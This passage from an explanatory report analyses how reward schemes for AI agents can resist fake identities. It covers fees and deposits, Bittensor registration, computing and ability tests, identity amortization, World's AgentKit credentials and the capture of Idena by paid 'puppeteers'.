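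Friedman and Resnick prefer fees to deposits in one respect, because a deposit requires someone to decide when a player forfeits it and a fee does not. This still seems right, and it is the main argument for a plain fee in a marketplace without a trusted operator.

### Limiting what an extra identity can gain

A designer can take the cost of an extra identity as given and limit the gain from it, rather than set a fee to match the gain. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) does this for votes between two options. If extra votes are free, the best rule that gives nobody a reason to cast them is to accept a unanimous result and otherwise toss a coin, even when the vote is 100 to 1.

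Suppose everyone's first vote is free, each extra vote costs c, and getting the preferred option is worth 1. When both options have some support, the leading one can safely win with a probability of 1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.15, an option with a two-vote lead wins 80% of the time, and one with a four-vote lead always wins. In a large electorate the lead is usually big enough to guarantee a win, so the rule almost always chooses the majority's option. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extended the approach to arbitrary identity costs.

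The result is much worse if voters can share the cost. Suppose the vote is tied at two each and an extra vote costs c = 0.15. If the two supporters of one option each buy an extra vote, their chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.3 and pays 0.15. A rule that resists such groups must give extra votes much less influence. If c is 0.1 and each option has between a third and two thirds of the support, this rule chooses the minority's option at least 40% of the time as the electorate grows.

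This approach would suit agents voting on whether to accept a piece of work, because voters get their first vote free and care about the outcome. It is less useful for dividing a reward pool, where participants care about the payment itself. If each account pays the same fee and can gain no more than that fee, honest participants make no profit either.

Markets that trade goods may be easier to protect. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, analyses a mechanism through which traders exchange bundles of indivisible goods. In a sufficiently large market of n identities, he shows that a controller cannot profit from k of them if maintaining them costs at least

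k·K·n^(−1/2 + ε) + k·B/n

where K and B are constants and ε is a small positive number. The first term covers what each identity could gain by misreporting what it wants. The second covers what the controller could gain by moving prices, which depends on her share of all identities, k/n. Both terms become smaller per identity as the market grows. The fee for a fixed pool of money shrinks too, but the honest reward shrinks with it. A trader in a large exchange can still get the goods she came for, so the fee should take up less and less of what she gains.

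The formula shows how the charge should change with the size of the market, but not how much it should be. B depends on how sharply demand responds to a change in the mix of traders and how much traders care about prices, and Nag assumes that both are well behaved. He also proves that if creating identities is free, a controller who keeps a fixed share of them as the market grows may be able to profit from manipulation at any market size.

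### Registration on Bittensor

Bittensor is a network that pays people in a cryptocurrency, TAO, for supplying AI services. It combines a fee, a limit on places and an optional deposit. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) describes 128 active subnets in March 2026, each a market for one task such as generating text or classifying images. "Miners", who do the work, share 41% of the new TAO that a subnet receives. "Validators", who score the work, share another 41%, and the subnet's owner gets 18%. A key can hold only one place in a subnet, so a miner who wants two places registers two keys.

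There is no single registration price. In Bittensor's *Registration burn*, the default settings allow anything from 0.0005 to 100 TAO, which was 17 cents to $34,500 at the March 2026 price of about $345 per TAO. The price rises by 26% after each registration, whoever makes it, and halves every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. Subnet owners can change these settings. (The $470,000 that Miller (2026), in *Bittensor's Subnet Registration Costs Soar to $470,000*, reported in June is the price of creating a whole subnet.)

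The rising price does more to deter rapid registration than to limit how many keys an attacker registers. Starting from the minimum price, an attacker who registered fifty keys in quick succession would pay about 200 TAO, or $69,000, because every ten registrations raise the price roughly tenfold. But after a single registration, the price takes only 24 minutes to fall back. On a subnet where nobody else was registering, the attacker could spread the fifty registrations over 20 hours and pay less than $9.

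On a busy subnet she would have to compete with other entrants. According to Bittensor, the fee should settle at what the marginal entrant is willing to pay, which is the amount that entrant expects to earn from a place. Competition would then push the fee towards the entire reward, as in the break-even formula for a large pool, and honest entrants would pay it too.

A subnet has 256 places by default, and Bittensor reserves no more than 64 of these for validators. When a subnet is full, each new registration evicts the participant with the lowest earnings. Bittensor's *Mining* describes a protected period, about 13.7 hours by default, before newcomers can be evicted. Eviction removes idle accounts, but it does little to stop someone with a good miner from running a second copy. If validators score the quality of answers and both copies answer equally well, each receives a full miner's share,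 and the second copy may displace an honest beginner. Newcomers pay the fee and are also distrusted at first, earning less than identical established miners for a while.

According to Taostats' *Miner collateral*, Bittensor subnet owners can now lock up to 95% of the registration price as a deposit, though the feature is off by default. Miners recover the deposit only by earning rewards. Validators judge misconduct themselves, with no central ruling. If they think a miner is cheating, they stop scoring it, so its earnings stop and the rest of its deposit stays frozen.

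Bittensor's *Registration collateral* claims that Sybils lose their deposits in practice, but that claim concerns accounts that register and never earn anything. A duplicate that does acceptable work earns its deposit back, just as an honest miner does.

Even when cheating is detectable, a refundable deposit can deter it less than a fee of the same size. In one of Bittensor's own examples, a miner pays 10 TAO to register, then earns 80 TAO with a trading strategy that appears excellent until it collapses. If the whole price is a fee, she makes 70 TAO and can start again with a new key. In the deposit version, the subnet burns 1 TAO and locks 9, releasing a fifth of a token for every token she earns. Bittensor presents this as a reversal of her incentives, but she recovers the entire deposit once she has earned 45 TAO. If she still reaches 80 before validators notice, she makes 79 TAO, assuming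 that the subnet's token holds its value. At the same price, a deposit can never cost an attacker more than a fee, because some of it may come back. Its advantage is that the subnet can charge a much higher price without ruining honest miners. In this example, the price would have to be about 96 TAO to remove the profit, and an honest miner would eventually recover all but 9.6.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analyses 121,567 wallets across 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets received about 24% of the rewards, and this share ranged from 12% to 56% across subnets. Rewards were much more evenly spread among miners (average Gini coefficient 0.53) than among validators (0.98), where 0 means that everyone receives the same and 1 that a single wallet receives everything. Miners' rewards correlated more strongly with the amount of TAO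 they had staked than with their performance scores.

These figures do not measure how common Sybil attacks are, because Lui and Sun could observe wallets but not who controlled them. If some controllers spread their earnings over many wallets, the real concentration is higher than they measured. Their data also end just before Bittensor made a major change to how it values subnets, so the figures do not reflect its current rules.

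### Honest agents behind one account

A fee per account gives honest participants a reason to share an account. In the ten-agent pool with a fee of $81.82, each owner keeps $18.18. If six of them share one account, the organiser splits the pool among five accounts and pays each $200. After the fee, the six have $118.18, or $19.70 each. Smaller groups would lose by merging at this fee, but larger ones gain more. If all ten merge, they collect the full $1,000 for one fee and keep $91.82 each.

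Owners have a stronger incentive to merge into one account when organisers pay in proportion to work, because merging then saves a fee without reducing rewards. They must trust whoever holds the account, which may deter owners who don't know each other. Still, an organiser who wanted ten independent checks may end up with one account and no way of knowing how many checkers are behind it.

Charging for capacity instead of accounts removes this incentive. Bittensor describes a marketplace for graphics processors where miners lock 25 of the subnet's tokens for each machine. A miner with four machines locks 100 tokens, the same total as four miners with one machine each. Sharing an account therefore saves nothing, but validators have to verify the number of machines.

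### The cost of one more account

With a plain fee, each additional accepted identity costs an attacker the fee, minus anything she gets back through recycling. With a deposit, it costs her the interest plus any expected forfeit, and she can expect to forfeit almost nothing if her duplicates do acceptable work. An honest entrant pays the same fee and, with a deposit, must also have the cash available. In the ten-agent pool, a fee high enough to deter a second account takes $82 of an honest entrant's $100. Duplicates remain profitable wherever an account earns more than it is charged. An owner can also run any number of copies behind one account without paying again.

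## Tests of computing power, hardware and other resources

An organiser can set a *resource test* instead of charging a fee. Applicants must then show that they have computing power, hardware or another scarce resource before the organiser accepts their identities. A fee lets an attacker open as many accounts as she can pay for, whereas a resource test could in principle cap the number, because a machine working at full capacity on one test cannot pass another at the same time. The cap holds only under strict conditions, and even then it rises with the attacker's hardware.

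### Douceur's test

Douceur describes a puzzle that measures computing power. The organiser sends each applicant a different large random number, and the applicant must find two more numbers so that hashing all three together gives an output ending in a set number of zeros. The hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that applicants can only guess. Each additional zero doubles the expected number of guesses, but the organiser can check an answer with a single calculation. The organiser sets the difficulty so that the weakest machine it wants to admit can just finish in time.

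Similar tests exist for other resources. To test storage, the organiser gives each identity a large block of random data and later asks for excerpts. To test communication, it broadcasts a request and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short interval.

An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the test admits can do the work of ρ such participants, so she can present ρ identities, rounded down to a whole number. Making the puzzle harder reduces this number only by shutting out the weakest honest participants.

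The limit of ρ also holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If applicants can choose their own time, one machine can take the test repeatedly under new names, and Douceur concludes that an attacker can then present any number of identities. A single graphics card, for example, could pass a one-hour test 720 times in a 30-day month. Each pass still uses an hour of computing, so the test is in effect an entry fee equal to the cost of the electricity.

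In a storage test, the organiser can keep asking each identity for new excerpts from its block of stored data, so an attacker who deleted one identity's block to make room for the next would fail. But the block has to fill most of the weakest participant's disk, which leaves little room for other work. Douceur suggests using data that somebody wants stored, encrypted differently for each participant.

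Simultaneous testing was difficult in the networks Douceur considered, where many machines had to test one another without a coordinator. A reward scheme usually has an organiser, who can set one test time for everyone, such as noon on the first of the month. Agents that exist for only a few seconds would miss the test, but simultaneous testing seems realistic for longer-lived agents. It is much harder to ensure that participants have roughly equal resources.

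### A data centre against nine hobbyists

Suppose nine hobbyists with one graphics card each compete for the $1,000 pool with a data centre that has 1,000 cards. The data centre can pass, 1,000 times at once, any test that a hobbyist can pass. It would hold 1,000 of the 1,009 identities and collect $991, leaving each hobbyist with 99 cents. If the organiser makes the test hard enough to need eight cards, the data centre still gets 125 identities and the hobbyists get none.

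The data centre would earn more by presenting fewer identities, because each test uses computing time. If the test takes an hour and an hour on one card costs $2, the data centre makes the most profit with 58 identities, which cost $116 and collect $866. In a pool with ten owners, the test would have to use $81.82 of computing, the same as the break-even fee, to make even a second identity unprofitable. Every hobbyist would also have to pay for that computing, which is about 41 hours on one card.

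The test is cheaper for someone who owns cards that would otherwise be idle than for someone who rents, because the owner pays only for electricity. Rental also makes ρ hard to determine, because an attacker may be able to rent 1,000 cards for just the hour of the test, whereas Douceur treats an attacker's resources as fixed.

If every participant presents as many identities as its computing power allows, dividing rewards equally among identities divides them in proportion to computing power. This suits an organiser who is buying computing power, although paying for it directly would be simpler. An organiser who wants ten independent opinions gets little from this arrangement, since one company may supply nearly all of them.

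### Letting accepted identities vouch for others

An organiser with too many applicants to test could let accepted participants vouch for the rest, but an attacker with enough accepted identities can then vouch for as many more as she likes. If ten participants must vouch for each applicant, an attacker only needs a data centre that can pass ten tests at once.

Vouching also fails if honest participants test applicants at different times. Suppose 1,000 honest participants each run their own tests and an applicant needs ten of them to vouch for it. Even the weakest machine can pass ten participants' tests under one name, then another ten's under a second name, and so on until it has 100 identities.

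A fixed multiple like this still weakens a vote, though less than an unlimited number of identities would. If a vote is safe while fewer than a third of the identities are hostile, and each attacker holds 100 identities, then the vote is safe only while fewer than about one participant in 200 is an attacker. Douceur's rougher formula gives one in 300.

### One-time and recurring costs

An attacker who buys hardware to pass a test can use it again in the next round. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines how such reuse affects the cost of an attack over time. It defines C(s,T) as the least an attacker must spend to hold as much influence as s independent participants for T consecutive periods. This cost includes the initial purchase of the resource, any recurring spending, and the overhead of coordinating the identities.

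Suppose an attacker wants 50 identities and each needs a $1,000 graphics card. She pays $50,000, whether she keeps the identities for a month or a year. If each identity must instead use $100 of electricity every month, she pays $5,000 for one month but $60,000 for a year.

The paper identifies four properties that together let an attacker reuse a resource cheaply:

- **Divisibility:** she can split the resource among identities at no extra cost.
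- **Additive influence:** her total influence depends on how much of the resource she has, however she divides it.
- **Reusability over time:** what she used in one period is still available in the next.
- **Transferability:** she can move the resource from one identity to another.

If a mechanism has all four properties and coordination is cheap enough, the attacker's cost C(s,T) grows more slowly than s × T, because she buys enough of the resource for s participants once and then pays only for coordination. Maleki and colleagues put mining hardware and money locked up as a stake in this class. They conclude that a designer who wants costs to grow with both s and T must choose a mechanism that lacks at least one of the properties.

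Removing one property may not be enough, because reusability alone seems to produce the result. An attacker who buys the minimum resource for each of s identities can keep using it, even if she can't split it further or move it. Replacing additive influence with a square-root rule wouldn't change this, and would give her a reason to split her resources among more identities. A designer should therefore look first for a recurring cost.

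The model also counts only new spending, so it leaves out depreciation and the interest lost on locked money. That lost interest is a small recurring cost that grows with the number of identities and how long the attacker holds them.

The attacker's cost is certain to grow with both the number of identities, s, and the number of periods, T, if a resource meets three conditions: each identity needs its own channel with a limited output per period, nobody can credit that output to another identity, and nothing carries over to the next period. It follows almost directly that the attacker spends at least r × s × T, where r is the minimum that an active identity must spend in each period.

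It is difficult to find a real resource that meets these conditions. Maleki and colleagues propose live human participation and work tied to a particular device, but acknowledge that people can rent out attested devices and outsource or automate the human tasks. Electricity doesn't meet the conditions, because a miner can direct it to any identity, but it has to be bought again in every period. Repeated computing tests could therefore impose a recurring cost on each agent identity, if each one has to do its own work.

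### Sharing one resource among many identities

An attacker can also save money by using one resource for several identities at the same time. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, analyse this saving. *Identity amortization* is a fall in the cost per identity because one resource serves several identities. Suppose a resource costs K and can serve up to m identities, and each identity also has a cost c that it cannot share. If every identity has its own resource, g identities cost

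g(K + c)

With sharing, they cost

K⌈g/m⌉ + gc

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose a resource costs $10 (K) and supports up to 20 identities (m), and each identity costs a further $0.10 (c). If every identity needs its own resource, 100 identities cost 100 × $10.10 = $1,010. If identities can share, the attacker needs only five resources, so she pays $50 for them and $10 in individual costs, a total of $60. An organiser who assumed separate resources would have expected almost 17 times the actual cost. The next identity would cost her $10.10, because the five resources are full, but the 19 after that would cost $0.10 each.

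AI agents routinely share hardware, since one server can run a model for many agents. If the organiser requires each agent to have access to a server, another identity can therefore cost much less than a server. The organiser would have to test all the agents at full load at the same time to find out whether they share a server.

#### Phone numbers

Maleki and colleagues apply their model to phone verification of Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014. A verification code for one account cost 14 cents, and a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents. They assume that one card could verify five accounts, because an earlier study found that 58% of abusive accounts used numbers linked to five or more accounts. An email address and a solved CAPTCHA added about half a cent per account.

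An estimate based on one code per account overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 with the expensive SIM cards and 4.3 with the cheap ones. These factors are calculated from published prices, not from measurements of what attackers spent. With recent code prices from the United States and Britain, but the old SIM prices, the factor ranges from 1.2 to 4.3. Market prices do fit the theory. The cheapest verified accounts sold for 8.5 cents, well below the 14.6 cents it cost to verify one account separately, so sellers must have been sharing numbers or using something cheaper, such as free internet phone numbers.

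Raising the price of a resource is regressive when it adds more to an honest participant's cost per identity than to an attacker's. In the $10 example, doubling K raises the cost of a single honest identity from $10.10 to $20.10. The total cost of the attacker's 100 identities rises from $60 to $110, an increase of 50 cents per identity.

The effect is worse if honest people and attackers buy different things. When SIM cards cost 42 cents, an honest user buys a code and an attacker buys cards. Only the honest user then pays for a one-cent increase in the price of a code, while a one-cent increase in the price of a card affects only the attacker, who pays 12 cents more for 60 accounts.

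A limit on sharing can be more precise. Three codes cost the same as one 42-cent card, so sharing a card saves money only from the fourth account onwards. A limit of three accounts per number would remove the saving and raise the attacker's cost for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74, without changing the price of a single account. However, the organiser would need to know which accounts share a number, and the limit would inconvenience people with good reasons to keep several accounts.

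#### Relays in the Tor network

Tor is a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' servers, called relays. To make it expensive for one party to run many relays, Tor allowed only two at each internet address. It raised the limit to four in February 2023 and to eight at the end of June.

Maleki and colleagues calculated what an attacker would pay to run a quarter of the relays that serve as directories for hidden websites. Tor had 2,814 such relays before the change, so the attacker would need to add 938. The higher limit on relays per address reduced the number of addresses needed from 469 to 118, which cut the modelled cost of the attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to the cost of running a relay. The saving is 25% if the two cost the same and 68% if an address costs 20 times as much. They found no reliable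 figure for this ratio.

The calculation assumes a fixed number of honest relays, but the network grew after the limit rose. With the relay count from late August 2023, the attack would cost 16% more than before the first change if an address and a relay cost the same, but 28% less if an address cost five times as much as a relay. Nobody has shown that an attacker took advantage of the new limit. The organiser of an agent market could make the same mistake by trying to help honest operators with a higher limit on agents per server, without recalculating the cost of an attack.

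### Making heavy attackers spend more

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) sets out a common argument against defences that burn resources. Honest parties must burn resources worth more than the prize, or an attacker could profit by burning more than they do. They must do so again every time there is a prize to defend, so the total burned would soon exceed the prize's value. The *Notes* also cite less pessimistic work.

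Honest participants may not have to match the attacker's computing work. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) presents an algorithm, Ergo, that requires much less work from them than a heavy attacker does. Each newcomer solves a puzzle whose difficulty is 1 plus the number of identities that joined recently, meaning within roughly the time it would normally take for one honest newcomer to arrive. When arrivals and departures since the last check add up to an eleventh of the membership, Ergo carries out a purge. This is in effect Douceur's simultaneous test: everyone must solve a puzzle of difficulty 1 at the same time, and those who fail lose their membership.

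If an attacker registers x identities just before an honest newcomer arrives, the attacker's puzzles have difficulties 1, 2, 3 and so on up to x. Solving them takes x(x + 1)/2 units of work in total, while the newcomer's puzzle takes x + 1. The newcomer's work therefore grows roughly with the square root of the attacker's.

The attacker's arrivals make purges more frequent, and existing members must spend resources on each purge. Each member spends one unit per purge, and a purge happens after arrivals equal to an eleventh of the membership, so each arrival adds up to about 11 units to the members' combined spending. The table gives illustrative totals for each honest newcomer. The totals leave out departures and the attacker's own spending on purges, and are calculated as if no purge interrupts her registrations.

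| Fake identities per honest newcomer | Attacker pays | Honest newcomer pays | Existing members pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 55 | 11 | 121 |
| 24 | 300 | 25 | 275 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 101 | 1,111 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,001 | 11,011 |

Honest participants spend more than the attacker until she registers 24 identities for each newcomer. With 1,000 identities per newcomer, they spend about 2% of what she does. Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the attacker spends A per second and J honest participants join per second, honest spending grows no faster than

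√(AJ) + J

apart from constant factors, which increase if honest arrivals are very irregular. This is what they mean by honest participants spending "asymptotically less" than the attacker: their share of the total shrinks as the attack grows.

In simulations based on four networks, including Bitcoin and the file-sharing network BitTorrent, the Ergo defence reduced the resources that honest participants used by a factor of up to about 100 compared with earlier defences. Adding a classifier that recognised fake identities with 98% accuracy raised that factor to as much as 1,000. The classifier relied on patterns of connections between accounts, so it may be less accurate against agents that can connect with one another automatically.

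The proof that Ergo keeps fake identities below 1/6 of the total assumes that the attacker can solve no more than 1/18 of the puzzles when everyone is solving them at once. The algorithm also needs closely synchronised clocks, honest arrivals that do not fluctuate too much, and a server or small committee to run it. Ergo cannot identify honest participants, so it estimates their arrival rate from changes in total membership. In the simulations, the estimate was between 0.08 and 4 times the true rate.

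A large data centre could easily break the assumption about computing power. The data centre competing with nine hobbyists has 99% of the cards, so a purge would remove hardly any of its identities. Agent markets that attract both companies and hobbyists need another way to limit large operators before they can rely on Ergo's guarantee.

The guarantee also falls short of what a reward scheme needs. If an organiser splits $1,000 equally and fake identities make up just under a sixth of the total, the attacker can still collect about $167. She can keep the puzzles easy by registering a few identities at a time, much as a patient attacker can wait for Bittensor's registration price to fall. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (2022), which applies a similar approach to attacks that overload a server, does not assume that attackers are rational and leaves a mechanism for selfish but rational parties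 to future work. Ergo makes disruption require more computation, which matters most if the attacker is willing to lose money, whereas an attacker who wants a profit will choose the most profitable scale of attack.

### Tests of ability

Solving puzzles produces nothing useful, so an organiser might prefer to test whether an agent is good at its job. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a network whose members run their own language models, answer users' questions and rank one another's answers. A new member has to answer test questions in the subjects it claims to know. Each correct answer counts for the amount of computing the question requires, and the member qualifies when its total reaches a threshold. *Fortytwo* calls this a compute stake.

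Larin and colleagues argue that identities are hard to multiply because building a competent member takes both computing and skill in choosing and adjusting a model. But the owner needs that skill only for the first member, and every copy of it will pass the same tests. The network generates new versions of its questions so that applicants can't memorise the answers, but a copy can solve a new question as well as the original.

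An owner pays to build an agent once and can spread that cost over any number of identities, which is called identity amortization. Suppose a good agent costs $5,000 to build and each qualification test uses $3 of computing. One identity then costs $5,003 and 100 cost $5,300, so each extra identity adds only $3. The organiser can therefore rely only on the test cost, and not on any of the $5,000, to deter extra identities.

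Fortytwo's own formula for the cost of entry is consistent with this. It multiplies the number of identities by the cost of a test and the number of tests, and leaves out the cost of developing the model. The formula for running costs includes separate computing costs for each identity in every round, but an owner could avoid much of this expense by generating one answer and submitting reworded versions under several identities.

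If one machine combines several of Douceur's puzzles and solves them together, the organiser can detect the sharing because the solutions have a common form. Matching answers to ordinary questions don't reveal sharing, because two independent agents should both give the correct answer. Giving each identity different questions would force the owner to compute each answer separately, but the organiser then couldn't compare several answers to the same question.

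Fortytwo also reduces the influence of members that seem to favour one another. For each pair, it records how often one ranks the other's answer in the top half, and applies a penalty if this happens over 20% more often than expected by chance. This could expose an attacker whose fake members promote bad answers. But a duplicate that gives good answers and ranks honestly can earn money without favouring the attacker's other duplicates.

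Taken literally, the formula would also penalise members for performing well. In a network of 35 members, an excellent member might place in the top half 90% of the time. Even if nobody was colluding, a penalty setting at the low end of the suggested range would cut its weight for each pair to about 6% of the original. Larin and colleagues report that attacks using multiple identities were never profitable in their simulations once the penalty was strong enough, provided that entry cost far more than operation. Honest members would also have to pay that high entry cost.

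Their experiments also give another reason not to ban copies. The test network had about 35 members but only three underlying models, including 17 instances of GPT-OSS 120B. Some instances used a setting that makes their answers more varied. Without this variation, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from about 85% to 76%. Several instances of one model can therefore be useful. However, accuracy levelled off at around 30 members, so a scheme that paid for every additional member would end up rewarding identities that added very little.

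### What another identity costs under a resource test

To get another identity accepted, an attacker needs whatever computing or hardware she cannot share with her existing identities. If everyone takes the test at once, she needs as much additional capacity as the weakest successful applicant has. If applicants take it at different times, she pays only for the computing used in another test, and she may pay almost nothing if her hardware has spare capacity that the test does not measure. An honest entrant has to own or rent the full minimum resource, be available for simultaneous tests, and pay again whenever the organiser repeats them. People with the least hardware may be unable to enter. An attacker can still have as many identities as her hardware supports, so one with a data centre can outnumber everyone else.

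## Proof that a unique human stands behind an agent

*Proof of personhood* is a credential showing that its holder is a human who has not already enrolled, ideally without revealing who they are. It can be used to count participants because each person has only one body, whereas a company can own a thousand graphics cards. An organiser who asks for this credential can let agents do the work and count the people behind them.

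The idea of proving that each participant is a unique human is older than AI agents. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) traces it to "pseudonym parties", regular gatherings that rely on the fact that a person can only be in one place at a time. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) set out two requirements for a digital version: an issuer must give each person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to link what a person does with it on different sites, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

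### From an iris scan to a shared quota

World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. In March 2026 it released a test version of AgentKit, a set of software tools that let a person lend her World credential to AI agents. The process has four steps:

1. The person visits an Orb, a device that scans her iris and converts the scan into a code. If the code matches nobody already enrolled, she receives a World ID, which she keeps in an app on her phone.
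2. When a site asks for proof, the app shows that she holds a valid World ID without showing which one. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it.
3. She registers her agent's wallet, a cryptographic key that can sign messages and hold money, in a public registry called AgentBook. According to a copy of AgentKit's instructions on SkillsMP, this ties the wallet to an anonymous identifier for the human. Each wallet needs registering only once.
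4. When the agent visits a site, the site sends it a message to sign. The site checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook, and finds out which anonymous human it belongs to.

Exa, a search service for AI agents, uses this process to give away free samples. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, each verified human gets 100 free searches a month and another 100 free requests for web page contents. All of that person's agents share the same allowance. Once they have used it up, they have to pay, as does any agent without a human in the registry.

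If one person registers 100 agents, Exa gives them 100 free searches in total because it counts humans. If it counted agents, they would get 10,000. Suppose one of the ten owners in the $1,000 pool has 100 agents and the others have one each. That owner would collect $917 if the organiser paid each agent equally, but $100 if it paid each human equally.

The credential therefore lets an organiser limit what one person can collect without limiting how many agents she runs, as a ban on duplicates would. This works only if the organiser counts claims per person. A site that only checks whether an agent has a human behind it, and pays every agent that passes, would still pay someone with 100 agents 100 times. AgentKit also lets sites offer human-backed agents a percentage discount, and unless the site caps each person's total discount, 100 agents can save 100 times as much as one.

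### How Idena's humans became puppets

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, tried to reward every human equally. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, follows the experiment until a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens, but their account of the project is unflattering.

Every one to three weeks, all participants took a test at the same time. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles, each made by another participant. Each puzzle showed the same pictures in two orders, one that told a story and one that made no sense, and the solver had to choose the story. Accounts gained status by passing repeatedly, reaching full "human" status after four tests, and lost it if they failed or stayed away too often.

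This is Douceur's simultaneous test with human attention in place of computing power. It kept bots from creating accounts during the period studied. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotes that a few unusually quick people could maintain two accounts, and very few could maintain three.

Idena also made accounts difficult to sell. It locked 20% of everything an account earned, and the owner could withdraw this stake only by giving up the account's verified status. A seller who kept a copy of the private key, the secret code that controls an account, could withdraw the stake after the sale and leave the buyer with an account that was no longer verified. The stake grew as the account aged, so the most valuable accounts were the riskiest to buy.

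With bots and sales both blocked, operators paid people to take the test, but held the private keys and collected the rewards themselves. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators "puppeteers". In December 2020, one of them told the Idena team about more than 500 people in Russia who took the tests for local currency or recruited others. An Indonesian operator later turned out to have over 1,400 accounts run by paid participants. Some participants used altered software that hid the key from them, so they could not have taken control of their accounts even if they had understood what the accounts were worth.

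Low wages made this attractive. An account's median reward was $14 per test, for about 15 minutes of work including preparation. At the median hourly wages that Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, that work cost 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia, less than even the lowest reward of $1.60. Puppeteers paid people outside the blockchain, so nobody knows their real margins, but one who paid the local median wage could have kept nearly all of the typical reward.

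#### A reform that made farming cheaper

Idena first responded by adding warnings to the test software, but they had little effect. In March 2021 it tried to get the groups to operate openly by letting accounts join a declared pool, which ran a single node (the software that helps maintain the blockchain) for all of them and had a single vote. Participants no longer had to hand over their keys to have a node run for them.

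The reform succeeded in making pools visible, but it also cut their costs. Suppose a pool has *a* accounts, each earning *c* from tests and *m* from maintaining the blockchain. Each account costs *t* for the participant's time, and a node costs *n*. The pool's profit changed from

a(c + m − t − n)

to

a(c + m − t) − n

because one node now served every account. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while people with independent accounts fell from 62% to 27%.

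Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined the 31 largest pools. All showed signs that someone other than the participant held the keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at once or sending all their earnings to one wallet. Transfers between pools suggested that some had the same operator, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities, less than 0.6% of all the separate entities on the network.

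| Group in May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accounts | 27% | 18% |
| All pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| The 23 entities | at least about 40% | about 48% |
| The three largest entities | about 19% | about 24% |

The evidence that outsiders controlled accounts is stronger than the evidence that participants were puppets. A well-informed person might let an operator hold her key for convenience, and the blockchain record would look the same. But operators with about 14% of all accounts admitted paying people to take the tests, and the participants, who would have been the pools' customers if they had joined for convenience, never complained in public. The operator of one Egyptian pool supplied pictures of children taking part. The 40% figure may also be too low, because Ohlhaver and colleagues did not examine another 84 sizeable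 pools, which held about a fifth of the accounts.

Puppeteers took over the rewards, but each pool had one vote regardless of its size, so independent participants still held about 89% of the voting power. In May 2022 they used it to move Idena to "sublinear identity staking", a compromise between paying per person and paying per token locked up. Under this system, an account's influence or reward rises with its stake, but less than proportionally.

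Under such a rule, a puppeteer who cashes out quickly has little stake in each account and presumably earns less. The rule can't replace the human test, because someone with a large stake gains by dividing it among several accounts, as with the square-root rule for miners. Idena therefore still has to make those accounts hard to obtain. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that the change moved incentives away from puppeteering but created new problems, which they leave to another essay.

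### When renting a credential pays

An attack with rented credentials is profitable if

rent < reward gained − running costs

The reward gained from one more identity is the split gain, which is $81.82 for a second identity in the $1,000 pool with ten owners. If running a second agent costs $5, the owner can pay up to $76.82 to use someone else's credential without losing money.

Public prices for credentials are scarce and mostly old. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 reports that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered verified World accounts, with credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. They also cite an allegation that a World ID once cost $30. That price is three years old and unconfirmed, so it is only an illustration here.

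At $30 per credential and with no running costs, one owner in the ten-owner pool would profit most by buying seven extra credentials. She would pay $210 and collect $471, while each of the other nine owners would see their payment fall from $100 to $59. If the pool paid out every month and each credential lasted a year, each would cost $2.50 a month. She would then buy 50 extra credentials, pay $125 a month and collect $850, and the other owners would each get less than $17.

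Someone running many agents may get the first few credentials for free, because friends and relatives can enrol and lend theirs. Strangers may not charge much either, since a person who never uses Exa loses nothing by lending out their free searches.

Delegation could make renting easier than it was at Idena. AgentKit's steps require the holder to approve a wallet but do not establish that the holder owns it. The holder could therefore approve a stranger's agent without giving away her key or her phone. The buyer takes some risk, since the holder could also approve other buyers' agents, and they would all share one quota. A buyer can avoid most of that risk by using the quota on the first day of each month.

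In December 2023, World planned to let people replace a credential at an Orb, which would cancel the old one and so could discourage outright sales. Idena's experience suggests that buyers would then pay people wages instead of buying their credentials. Ohlhaver and colleagues treat a market in stolen or sold accounts as a sign of weak protection, because puppeteering appears once accounts become difficult to sell.

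### Measuring the price of a fake

Organisers who knew the cost of a false identity could keep their rewards below it. Porobov defines the *price of forgery* as the money needed to obtain an identity that a given verification method will accept. This definition applies whether the attacker uses a bot, a stolen document or a paid human, so an organiser doesn't have to decide whether Idena's puppets were false identities or real people colluding.

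His proposed protocol, Upala, uses an auction to find the price of forging an identity. Everyone who passes the verification method can claim a sum of money by permanently destroying their identity. The sum starts low and rises in steps, perhaps daily. When the number of claims in one step passes a set threshold, the organiser records the sum as the price of forgery, lowers the sum and begins again.

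The amount available in total also matters, because an attacker may have to spend money on preparation before creating the first fake. Her profit is

n(S − c) − F

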